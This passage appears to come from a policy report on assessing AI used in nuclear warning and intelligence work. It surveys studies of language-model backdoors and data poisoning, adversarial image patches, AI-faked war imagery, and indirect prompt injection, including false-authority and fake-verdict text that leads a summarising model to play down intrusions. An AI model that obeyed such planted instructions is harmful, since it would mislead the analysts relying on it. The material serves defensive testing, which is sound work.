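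Hu and colleagues used far more poison than the gibberish experiment, though. Their 0.1% poisoning rate came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string backdoor fired on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Planting a dangerous action seems to take much more poison than planting nonsense, at least in small models. The planted command was also a fixed string. It is still an open question whether an attacker could plant something that adapts to the situation, such as a tendency to play down one country's troop movements.

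### Slant without a trigger phrase

For a model that summarises intelligence, poisoning that slants its output on one kind of task may be a more realistic danger than poisoning triggered by a secret phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained the models to insert a chosen item, such as the name of a country, into one type of writing, which in the main test was poems written from a title. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all settings, and 11 of the 12 models passed 70% in the setting where they were most vulnerable. Larger models were no safer. On other tasks the item appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

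Planting a country's name in a poem is very different from distorting a threat assessment. Sun and colleagues chose creative writing because the planted words blend in there, and they left out structured tasks, where the words would stand out. The attack also weakened as the text grew longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. But anyone who adapts a commercial model for military use should worry about the numbers involved, because a specialised fine-tuning set may be small and ten examples are easy to overlook. Results also varied widely between settings, so testers can learn little from one failed simulated attack about whether the next will fail.

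*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests tasks closer to the work of an intelligence staff. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The study trained models on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. When asked for a public briefing, they repeated the false claim in seven of nine answers. Some models stopped giving the inflated number but still told the arson story.

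The sample is small, and the three training runs differed considerably. Still, a briefing officer could face much the same problem if a false story about a rival's missile brigades left a wrong impression even after the wrong figure was gone.

Their other experiment bears on how to test for poisoning. They taught eight models false capital cities, then had each model play a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight capitals. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals. At a lower dose of false statements, some facts passed the direct test, but in one small model those facts still accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that flipped from the true capital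 to the false one. A fact check therefore cannot replace a test of the decisions that depend on the fact.

### Seeding the web

A government that wants foreign models to repeat its version of a border clash has no need of a hidden trigger. It can publish the story widely and hope that developers collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through if someone posted it as comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three measured shares:

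- 3.4% of pages in a large web archive carried comments;
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page;
- 5.5% of those got past the filters that developers use to remove poor material.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to attempt roughly 190,000, which could be done with automated posting. Graf and colleagues simulated this process without posting anything on live sites. They used one openly published set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter.

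Poisoned text affects the finished model only if its influence survives later training. In a second experiment, researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned to favour one company over its rival. The largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After ordinary instruction training, the gain fell to 2.6 points, and the two largest models kept less than 15% of the original effect.

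Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. Both results can be right if instruction training includes enough everyday questions and comparisons to erase a mild preference but rarely includes the backdoor's trigger. This explanation is a guess, and neither group trained a model near the size of a commercial one. The evidence so far suggests that seeding broad opinions is feasible but weak, though its effect on the largest models is unknown.

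Claims that state propaganda has "infected" chatbots also need care because a chatbot connected to a search engine may repeat a story it has just found online. Tian and Rizoiu describe a 2020 case in which Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. They class it as a problem of source selection because the falsehoods were not in the training data. Counting how often chatbots repeat a government's claims cannot separate the two causes. An assessor can partly separate them by asking again with search and all supplied documents switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from the search results or documents, which need different tests.

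Training data in languages with less text online deserves extra suspicion. Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker could supply a larger share of the text available in these languages, and a crisis may well involve one of them.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

No warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train classifiers on test flights, space launches, simulations and synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a program. Different people control each of these sources.

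Foreign test flights are an unusual source of data because the potential enemy decides what to fly and when. A rival that always tested a missile on one kind of trajectory would keep the other kinds out of everyone's archives without tampering with any files. The data would be authentic but a poor guide to what the missile looks like in war.

The engineers who simulate launches, often at a contractor, choose the assumptions about how a plume looks or how a warhead tumbles. Changing one assumption can alter every example the simulator produces, so the assessor should ask who can edit the simulator rather than count poisoned examples. When a language model writes the synthetic examples, its faults can carry over to models trained on them. Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a planted bias passed to models trained on a poisoned model's output, and in some cases grew.

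Users may also be able to alter a model, because some developers retrain on people's ratings of its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed on small models that one person with ordinary access could implant invented facts and false financial news using only prompts and votes. The attack took a few hundred interactions and did not noticeably lower scores on a general knowledge test. It relies on the developer using votes without filtering them. A warning centre that let analysts' ratings flow back into training would be exposed to a similar attack by anyone with an analyst's account.

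| | Closed sensor archive | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the data | Sensor crews, contractors, simulator engineers, and rivals through their own tests | Anyone whose text a crawler collects, the developer's staff and contractors, sometimes users |
| Can an assessor read the data | Yes, with clearance | Rarely, and there is far too much to read |
| Examples of a real attack | None | None, among a great deal of commentary and fiction |
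| Can the customer retrain it | Yes, at a cost | No |

The closed archive is much safer against outsiders. But it contains few real launches, which makes each record of one valuable, and the people who can change those records are the trusted people who would have to notice the change. All the main experiments described here used text. The closest to a sensor test is a small experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), where a backdoor made a classifier misread handwritten digits with a patch on them. Nobody has published a measurement of how many bad records it would take to plant a backdoor in a missile-warning classifier.

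### What each check can miss

The assessor wants provenance records that show which sensor or program produced each item, who labelled it, and who has changed it since. A cryptographic fingerprint taken at the start will expose later edits, and comparing the archive with an independent list of known launches will expose deletions. Neither check helps if the data was misleading from the beginning, for example because the rival chose its test flights to mislead or someone doctored the simulator. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest treating pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy and comparing snapshots of a page over time. Only the developer can do this, so the customer has to ask for evidence that the developer did.

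**Held-out tests.** These use examples that the developers kept out of training, and they are good at finding general weakness. For a backdoor, the arithmetic is discouraging. If a share *f* of the test cases contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − *f*) × (accuracy on clean cases) + *f* × (accuracy on triggered cases).

A tester who doesn't know the trigger will usually have no test cases that contain it, so *f* = 0 and the second term is zero. Even if one case in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed all of those cases, accuracy would drop by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

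Average accuracy is a bad measure in missile warning even without an attacker. A program could dismiss every event that American crews follow and still be right 99.9% of the time, because so few are real. The developer should therefore report missed launches separately, broken down by missile type and by the origin of the training data. Testers should also try each language-model prompt more than once, because a backdoor may not fire every time. If *q* is the chance that it fires in a single try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)³². The 10.5% that Hu and colleagues found with the rare string could correspond to a *q* of only about 0.35%, so one pass through the prompts might find almost nothing.

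An assessor with access to a model's weights can search for triggers, the inputs that set off the bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored language models. Three methods that use the model's internal mathematics to guide the search never found the planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding strings that broke the model's safety rules in some other way. Trying candidates one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger in the list of about 24,000 candidates.

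With 150 prompts per candidate, testing that list produces 3.6 million answers. Adding every two-piece phrase made from the same list would bring the total to about 86 billion. A trigger in sensor data would not be on a list of words. The tester must also know which behaviour to look for, and the threat model can supply behaviours to score, such as playing down the movement of mobile missiles. Hughes and colleagues also found indirect warning signs. Some poisoned models were unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules or had odd scores on tests of truthfulness. Such signs justify a closer look, but a model without them may still be poisoned.

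**Retraining from trusted data** is the most convincing check for a classifier small enough to rebuild. The assessor can leave out one supplier's records, train again and see which decisions change. Some will change even if those records are clean, because two clean training runs never agree completely. An assessor could correct for this as Tian and Rizoiu do, by training a second clean model and subtracting the disagreement between the two clean models. The method fails if the trusted data is also corrupt. Because there are so few real launches, leaving out a supplier may also remove the only examples of a type of missile.

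Training a poisoned model on clean data is a weaker remedy. It weakened the language-switching backdoor but left the one in Hu and colleagues' agents largely intact. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, at least in small models. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, training on the truth restored the correct facts but not the decisions based on them.

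A customer using a commercial language model can most nearly substitute for these checks by putting the same questions to a model from another developer. This may expose a fault introduced by one company's supplier or employee. It is much less likely to expose a story that someone seeded across the web, because both developers will have collected the same pages. The models would then agree because they share the same fault, which is a common-cause failure.

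## Testing live inputs: spoofed sensors, fabricated images and planted text

A model trained on clean data will still mislead its users if an adversary falsifies the model's inputs during a crisis. The adversary can choose the moment when staff have the least time to check them. It might spoof a sensor signal, fabricate an image or a report of events, or plant text containing instructions for a language model. An assessor has to test for each separately, because a safeguard against one may not stop the others.

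### Deceiving the instrument or deceiving the model

Some attacks target the sensor itself. A decoy is a real object that gives off heat or reflects radar waves much as a missile would. Jamming hides a radar's echoes in noise from another transmitter. An attacker can also create false echoes: a radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a transmitter that sends back delayed copies of the radar's pulses can make an object appear where there is none. The measurement is then misleading before any software processes it, so a learned classifier, a rule-based program and an experienced officer may all make the same mistake.

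An evasion attack exploits the model that interprets the measurement. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) made small changes to infrared images in the area around each target. An expert could still recognise the targets, but a neural-network detector could not find them.

An assessor can tell the two kinds of attack apart by giving the same raw data to the model, a trained person and a rule-based program. If only the model is wrong, the evidence is still in the data and a second check can find it. If all three are wrong, only another kind of sensor is likely to help. The assessor should also time the person's check. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, imagine a spoofed targeting system that mistakes an airliner for a military target. The image would be unlikely to fool a human eye, but the human supervisors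 cannot correct the error in time.

The idea of an evasion attack has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be the input, for example the brightness of every pixel in an image, and let *f*(*x*) be the label the model gives it. If that label is correct, the attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with the size of *d* no greater than ε.

The limit ε represents how much the attacker can change the input without being caught. It might cap the change to any single pixel, so that a person notices nothing. For a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, ε limits the area, and the attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but cannot alter the rest of the image.

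Tiny changes to an image can be enough to mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights shifts every pixel by 0.02, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift raises the score, so it rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the shifts go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore be accurate on images with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

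The same sum suggests that the danger is smaller when a system uses few inputs. If a launch classifier works from only four measurements, such as heat, speed, shape and altitude, tiny changes to them cannot add up to much. The attacker would have to change at least one of them a good deal, perhaps by flying the missile differently. Research on images therefore probably applies better to software that processes whole images than to this simpler kind of classifier.

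### What survives outside the computer

In most evasion research, researchers edit image files. An attacker in the field can only change the scene, and the camera's image of it then varies with distance, angle, light and blur. If *x* is the original scene, *d* is the attacker's change and *T* is one set of viewing conditions, the model receives *T*(*x* + *d*). The attack has to work under most of the conditions likely to occur, so the useful figure is the share of realistic views in which the model is wrong.

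*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a RAND-led field test of patches designed against four versions of a common object detector. The attack worked when the patches were pasted into image files. For one version, trained further on aerial photographs of cars, the larger patch reduced the accuracy score from 0.45 to zero. Another, trained on pictures from a low-flying drone, fell from 0.71 to 0.02. Its recall, roughly the share of real vehicles it found, only slipped from 0.77 to 0.73, so here the patch mainly made the model report vehicles that were not there. An assessor who recorded only the accuracy score would not know whether the attack caused false alarms or missed vehicles.

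The team then printed patches up to four feet square, fixed some to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed from a drone over a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Close-up phone pictures of the same patches did produce false detections, which suggests that printing was not the main problem. Hartnett and colleagues suspected that the patches failed because of scale. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove its effect.

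They concluded that such attacks did not seriously threaten overhead detectors at the time, but listed reasons for caution. The project had a small budget and no detector suited to the site, and it trained only one of its patches to withstand changes in size.

Others have had more success. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes printed patches filmed from a drone and from the balcony of a tall building, and calls the threat realistic. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report tests from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the detector. In digital images, patches on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. Roof patches worked better outdoors with parked cars in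 sunshine at the lower height, where they cut confidence by 75% and 71% in two sets of recordings, compared with 57% and 25% for ground patches. From the drone at 60 metres, the roof patch cut confidence by 25% to 79%, depending on the light and the recording.

These two papers may not be independent evidence. Woo and Lee cite another work alongside their physical results, and both papers describe filming from a drone and a tall building.

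Their digital test also included a control, a patch with a random pattern. A random patch on the roof lowered the accuracy score from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the purpose-made patch lowered it to 6.0%. Simply covering part of the car therefore accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. The purpose-made pattern mattered more on the confidence measure, which fell by 73% with that pattern and by 29% with the random one. A state that wants to hide a missile launcher would compare a patch with a tarpaulin or a shed, so testers should make the same comparison. Hartnett and colleagues make a similar point about stop signs, which a vandal can hide with a plastic sheet.

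Infrared sensors register only temperature, as *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) explains, so printed colours don't affect them and an attacker has to change how heat appears. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023), hot and cold blocks inside a person's clothing helped the wearer evade pedestrian detectors, both in image files and in physical tests. This method offers no obvious way to hide a missile launch, because an exhaust plume is vastly hotter than a pedestrian and a warning satellite is vastly further from its target.

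None of these experiments involved a missile, a warning satellite or a radar. Together they suggest that someone with a copy of the detector can sometimes weaken it from tens of metres away, and that success in image files is a poor guide to success outdoors. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers who can only change the scene, but not about an intruder who can edit the data on its way from the sensor to the model. Hartnett and colleagues mention this possibility for images that one service collects and another processes, a common arrangement when armed forces buy commercial satellite pictures. The image-file results are the relevant ones for any such link, and the tester should alter data in transit to find out whether the receiving software detects the change.

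### Fabricated pictures and reports

Intelligence staff also use public material. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), written by Chernavskikh and Palayer for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes decision-support software that draws on sensors, databases and open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of public material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. A fabricated image can therefore reach a briefing without anyone breaking into a network. Someone posts it, other accounts and newsrooms repeat it, and an analyst or a collection program saves it. A language model summarising the day's reports may then receive only an article about the image, leaving it unable to check the image itself for signs of forgery.

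The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in late February 2026 produced many examples. The New York Times identified more than 110 separate AI-generated images and videos about it in two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, fake pictures of the ship on fire spread across social media. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged.

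The Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted satellite images from "before" and "after" a strike that it said had completely destroyed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a report for the news agency AFP, says researchers traced the picture to a 2025 Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. A row of cars was parked in exactly the same positions in both versions. The post and its copies drew millions of views.

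However, genuine satellite pictures from Planet Labs did show damage to the American system, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. An analyst who exposed the fake and then dismissed the claim that the radar was damaged would have been wrong. Testers of a summarising model should therefore ask separately whether the picture is authentic and whether the event happened.

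The United States could check the state of its own radar by asking the crew. An ally or a third country would have had much more trouble, because commercial imagery became scarce just when people needed it. Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, which is longer than many crises last, and its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Such a delay prevents the kind of check Vantor had made in an unrelated case, when it used its own recent pictures to show that images of a burning airport terminal in Niger were fake.

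Other checks are less dependable. AFP found an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools in another fake satellite image, but an image without a watermark may be genuine or may come from a tool that doesn't add one. Fake accounts have also begun to pose as open-source investigators, so an analyst who looks online for an expert opinion may find one written by the forger.

Fakes also make people doubt genuine evidence. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes this as the main benefit of generative AI to every side in a war. Its example is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. A post claiming that a failed Iranian launch had hit the school got more than 750,000 views, though the verification group GeoConfirmed rejected the claim after locating the footage. In a nuclear crisis, staff might similarly dismiss a true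 report of a launch or a dispersal as one more fake. That would suit an attacker who wants to cause a missed alarm or paralysis.

Fake satellite imagery also circulated during the four-day war between India and Pakistan in May 2025. That conflict is more relevant here because both countries have nuclear weapons and little warning time. Chopra and Hindustan Times mention the fakes only in passing, so their reports are evidence that the images circulated, but not that they had any effect.

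None of these cases shows that an official acted on a fake, but briefings are secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it never happened. Millions of views are not evidence that a fake persuaded any analyst. Officials did react to the flood of fakes in general. President Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without giving evidence, accused Western media of coordinating with Tehran. The chair of the American broadcasting regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war. Neither reaction shows that the official was deceived by a fake. The Pakistani defence minister's tweet of 2016 is a clearer example of a forgery that drew a response from a senior official.

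### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the documents to be summarised as one stretch of text. It has to distinguish instructions from content by their wording and layout. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions inside a document.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies planted text in computer security, where analysts use language models to go through logs of network traffic. These logs record what each visitor sent, including the web addresses they requested and the usernames they tried, so intruders write some of the evidence the model examines. Intelligence staff face much the same problem when they give a model intercepted messages, captured documents or a rival's state media. A rival that expects a model to process this material can write it for the model as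 well as for its apparent reader.

The study used 200 artificial log entries for each combination of attack, task and defence, and 120 of the 200 recorded real types of intrusion. The planted text took four forms. The first told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the second imitated encoded text, and the third claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator. The fourth imitated the layout of the log, so that the entry seemed to end with an official verdict of "harmless". The analyst was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was rather old by 2026.

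The first two kinds mostly failed, and neither caused the model to classify any intrusion as harmless. The other two worked much better. The table gives the share of intrusions for which they succeeded.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and a phrase filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classifying | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
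| False authority, summarising | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, advising | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| False layout, classifying | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| False layout, summarising | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| False layout, advising | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error on the main figures is about seven to nine percentage points, so some of the smaller differences between defences may be due to chance. Across all attacks and tasks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. However, fixed answers did worse than simple labels against false authority when the model was classifying.

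Summaries were the most vulnerable task, which is a concern for intelligence work. The model makes one judgement when it classifies an entry, but when it summarises one it also chooses what to include and how strongly to put it. In the 96% case, it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly called an intrusion harmless. A monitoring program that searched summaries for a false verdict would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures. The tester should list beforehand the facts a sound summary must contain, such as "two brigades have left their garrison", and count how many are missing or weaker in the model's version.

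These figures come from one model, artificial logs and a different kind of text, so they do not predict how a current frontier model would handle an intercept. Newer models may resist these attacks. The study also shows how quickly knowledge of which attacks work goes out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that commands to disregard instructions would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but they never succeeded with the real model. A centre that tests with last year's attacks, or on a stand-in for the model it uses, could badly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

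One apparent remedy is to make the model choose from a list instead of writing prose. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that works only this way. It receives a description of the situation and a fixed set of actions, selects one, and reports a probability for each. They adapted 510 cases from an existing set of injection tests. In each case, a user had asked for something ordinary, and a software tool returned a result containing an instruction that served an attacker.

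The planted instructions raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen action by 4.3 percentage points, but Jev selected that action in only nine cases, or 1.8%. Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions weakened the attack, which then never succeeded. Wu and Lim next let an automated attacker see the probabilities and try 24 more versions of the text in each case. The highest average probability it reached was 8.4%, about double the starting figure. When they reran the best versions with fresh calls to the model, the attack succeeded in 18 cases, or 3.5%. The margin of error is wide, from zero to 10%, partly because 14 of the 18 successes involved the same goal, dispatching emergency services.

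Averages like these can mislead, because the effect of a small shift depends on how close the decision already was. Suppose the probability of the proper action exceeds that of the attacker's action by *M*. If planted text moves probability *s* from the proper action to the attacker's, the gap shrinks by 2*s*, and the decision changes once 2*s* is greater than *M*. A shift of four points therefore changes the decision when the gap is six points, but not when it is fifty.

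Wu and Lim's results fit this. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases in which the gap was ten points or less at the start, including those in which the model already preferred the attacker's action. Most of these attacks had succeeded before the automated attacker made any changes. Where the gap was larger, the attack succeeded in one of 468 cases when the planted text was only part of a longer document, and in four of 29 when the attacker had written most of what the model received. The cases were grouped this way after the experiment, so the pattern is a lead to follow up rather than an established rule.

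The low overall rate may understate the risk to a warning centre, because reports in a crisis are ambiguous and a model that has to choose between "exercise" and "preparation for attack" may often give the two nearly equal probabilities. An intercept may also contain only the adversary's own words. The assessor should therefore test with close cases and with documents written entirely by the adversary, and should record every shift in probability as well as every changed decision. Wu and Lim did not compare Jev with models that write text, and Jev cannot write a summary, so the study does not show that choosing from a list is safer than writing text.

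### How one false input becomes several confirmations

People trust a report more when several sources agree on it. Data fusion and summaries combine sources into one consistent account, and they can make a single falsehood look as if several sources support it.

Some fake pictures from the Iran war show how images from one supply chain can appear to have several independent sources. Der Spiegel removed several images from its coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. They had come from an agency called SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. The problem also affected Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying the chain with images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. A program that counted news organisations would have found five respectable German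 sources and no Iranian ones.

True reports are repeated in the same way. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* is a reprint of Chopra's AFP story, which the website SpaceWar also carried. A summary that said two outlets had confirmed the findings would be wrong, because both ran the same story.

Counting copied reports as independent can greatly inflate a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a rival preparing an attack are 1 to 100, and that a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if the preparations are real. One report raises the odds to 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 100, or about 21%. If the second and third are copies of the first, they add no information and the probability should stay at about 3%. Treating them as independent would be enough to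 make software overstate the probability about sevenfold.

Sensor fusion can also produce false confirmation. The software has to decide whether a hot spot in satellite data and a radar track belong to the same object. If an attacker creates a false radar return near a real but harmless heat source, the software may combine them into one event that two sensors appear to confirm. Some systems also use one sensor's alert to direct another. If the software then accepts a weaker signal at the expected location, ordinary clutter can pass as confirmation. Two sensors may also share a clock, a map or processing software, which exposes both to a common-cause failure. Any of these failures would defeat the purpose of dual phenomenology, even though the warning display would show that the rule had been met.

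A language model can remove evidence of manipulation when it summarizes its sources. It may turn three articles and an intercept into "multiple sources report", which leaves out where the information came from. If staff file that summary and another office's model retrieves it the next day, it counts as a further source. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a worry among advisers to NTI that keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions may not be enough if technology makes the underlying information unreliable. An officer who reads "multiple sources report", for example, has full authority to question the summary but no particular reason to do so.

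### Testing the inputs

To illustrate the tests, suppose the language model at the imaginary warning centre reports that, according to several sources, a rival's mobile missiles are outside their garrisons. The sources are a satellite image, three news articles and an intercepted message.

Testers begin by replacing genuine inputs with false ones, which security specialists call red-teaming. They should choose the false inputs to fit the threat model. An outsider might stage a convoy, publish a forged article or plant text in a message, while an intruder at a supplier might edit the image file. Testers should compare each false input with a random or harmless change of the same size, as Woo and Lee did with random patches, to see how much of the damage any disturbance would cause. The test set should also include true reports that look suspicious, such as a genuine dispersal announced in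 clumsy wording by an unfamiliar account. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual, including reports that a real attack has begun.

Next, the testers remove one source at a time and run the system again. If *p* is the probability of a dispersal with all the sources present, and *p*₋ᵢ is the probability without source *i*, then *p* − *p*₋ᵢ measures how much the conclusion depends on that source. If the probability drops a lot, the officer knows that the conclusion rests on a single piece of evidence. That evidence may still be accurate, because sometimes only one satellite was in the right place. As in the tests for backdoors, the testers need to run a language model several times at each step, because its answers vary.

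This test can seriously mislead when several inputs share a source. If the three articles all copied one agency photograph, removing any one of them leaves the conclusion unchanged, so it looks well supported. The tester has to trace where each input came from, then remove all those with the same origin together.

Tracing follows each claim in the summary back to the earliest item that supports it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific field behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and the same rule would suit a judgement that troop movements are routine. The tester checks whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and who wrote it. In the example, the tracing might end with one photographer, one satellite and one rival officer, in which case the summary should list those three origins by name. For sensors, the trace should include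 the software and reference data that each channel passed through. Tracing can show how many sources there are but not whether they are trustworthy, because a correct citation can still lead to a forgery.

Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly want people who use military AI to be able to cross-check information from several sources and systems. A second system helps only if it receives the original material. If both systems work from the same merged picture or summary, they will agree because they share that input, even when it is wrong.

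These tests should then be repeated by testers who know the defences and can adjust to them. Pandey and Bhujang did not allow their attackers to learn from the model's answers, so their 11.8% is not a worst case. Wu and Lim did, and the number of successes doubled. A test report should state how many attempts the attackers had, what they could observe and how success grew with more attempts. It should also separate the attempts used to improve an attack from those used to measure it, because a model's answers vary and an attacker who keeps the best of 25 results will sometimes keep a lucky one. In one of Wu and Lim's cases, an attack that succeeded partway through the process failed in the final check.

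If an attack never succeeds in testing, the results should still give an upper limit on its success rate. For *n* independent trials with no successes, that limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. It is 1% after 300 trials, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. The limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

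## Testing whether a model's behaviour can be predicted and steered

A rival can also try to steer a language model by staging real events that tend to make it recommend a harder or softer line. Checks for forgery would not detect this, because the events really happened.

The attack takes four steps, and each can fail:

1. The rival gets hold of the model the warning centre uses, or a close relative. This is easy with a commercial model, provided the rival knows which one it is and the developer has not retrained it since.
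2. It looks for cues that move the model's advice, by asking about the same crisis with and without each cue. What it learns may not carry over to a model with private instructions or settings.
3. It supplies the cue with troop movements, an ultimatum or a speech. Somebody at the centre still has to enter a description of the event into the model, and may leave out or reword the part that mattered.
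4. The cue moves the centre's model as it moved the copy. The rival cannot watch this happen, and the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

Whether anyone acts on the advice is a separate question. Most of the evidence concerns the second step. Researchers have put models into imaginary nuclear crises and measured what changes their choices, but none of the studies below includes an outside attacker trying to steer a model advising a government in such a crisis.

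### Early wargames and their settings

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used five language models of the time to play eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only one without the usual training on human ratings, escalated most, and its reasoning before one nuclear attack included "A lot of countries have nuclear weapons." The researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated.

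Those models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly because later studies built on it. Its central finding was that the models escalated without warning. An adviser that does this is dangerous, but a rival cannot steer it without being able to predict what it will do.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tested whether ordinary users could make its actions less escalatory. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. One of their two methods was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it almost to zero cut the average to 3.33, 48% below the score at temperature 1.

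The other method was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a summary of research on how conflicts escalate reduced the score by only 8%. Telling the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28%. Telling it to write down de-escalation strategies reduced the score by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions under that instruction.

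Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their results are less reassuring about manipulation, because a few dozen words more than halved the score and other words might raise it. They did not test whether this could happen, and they ran each version only ten times. An outsider can fairly easily get background information into the material a model reads, but adding such information hardly changed the score. The large effects came from instructions, which normally only the model's owner can give. Planting instructions is a separate attack with its own tests.

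A rival rehearsing on a copy of the model also has to guess the centre's settings. If the centre runs its model at a low temperature with a de-escalation instruction, a rival who rehearses with the default settings could expect far more aggressive advice than the centre will get.

### Eight models and 151 scenarios

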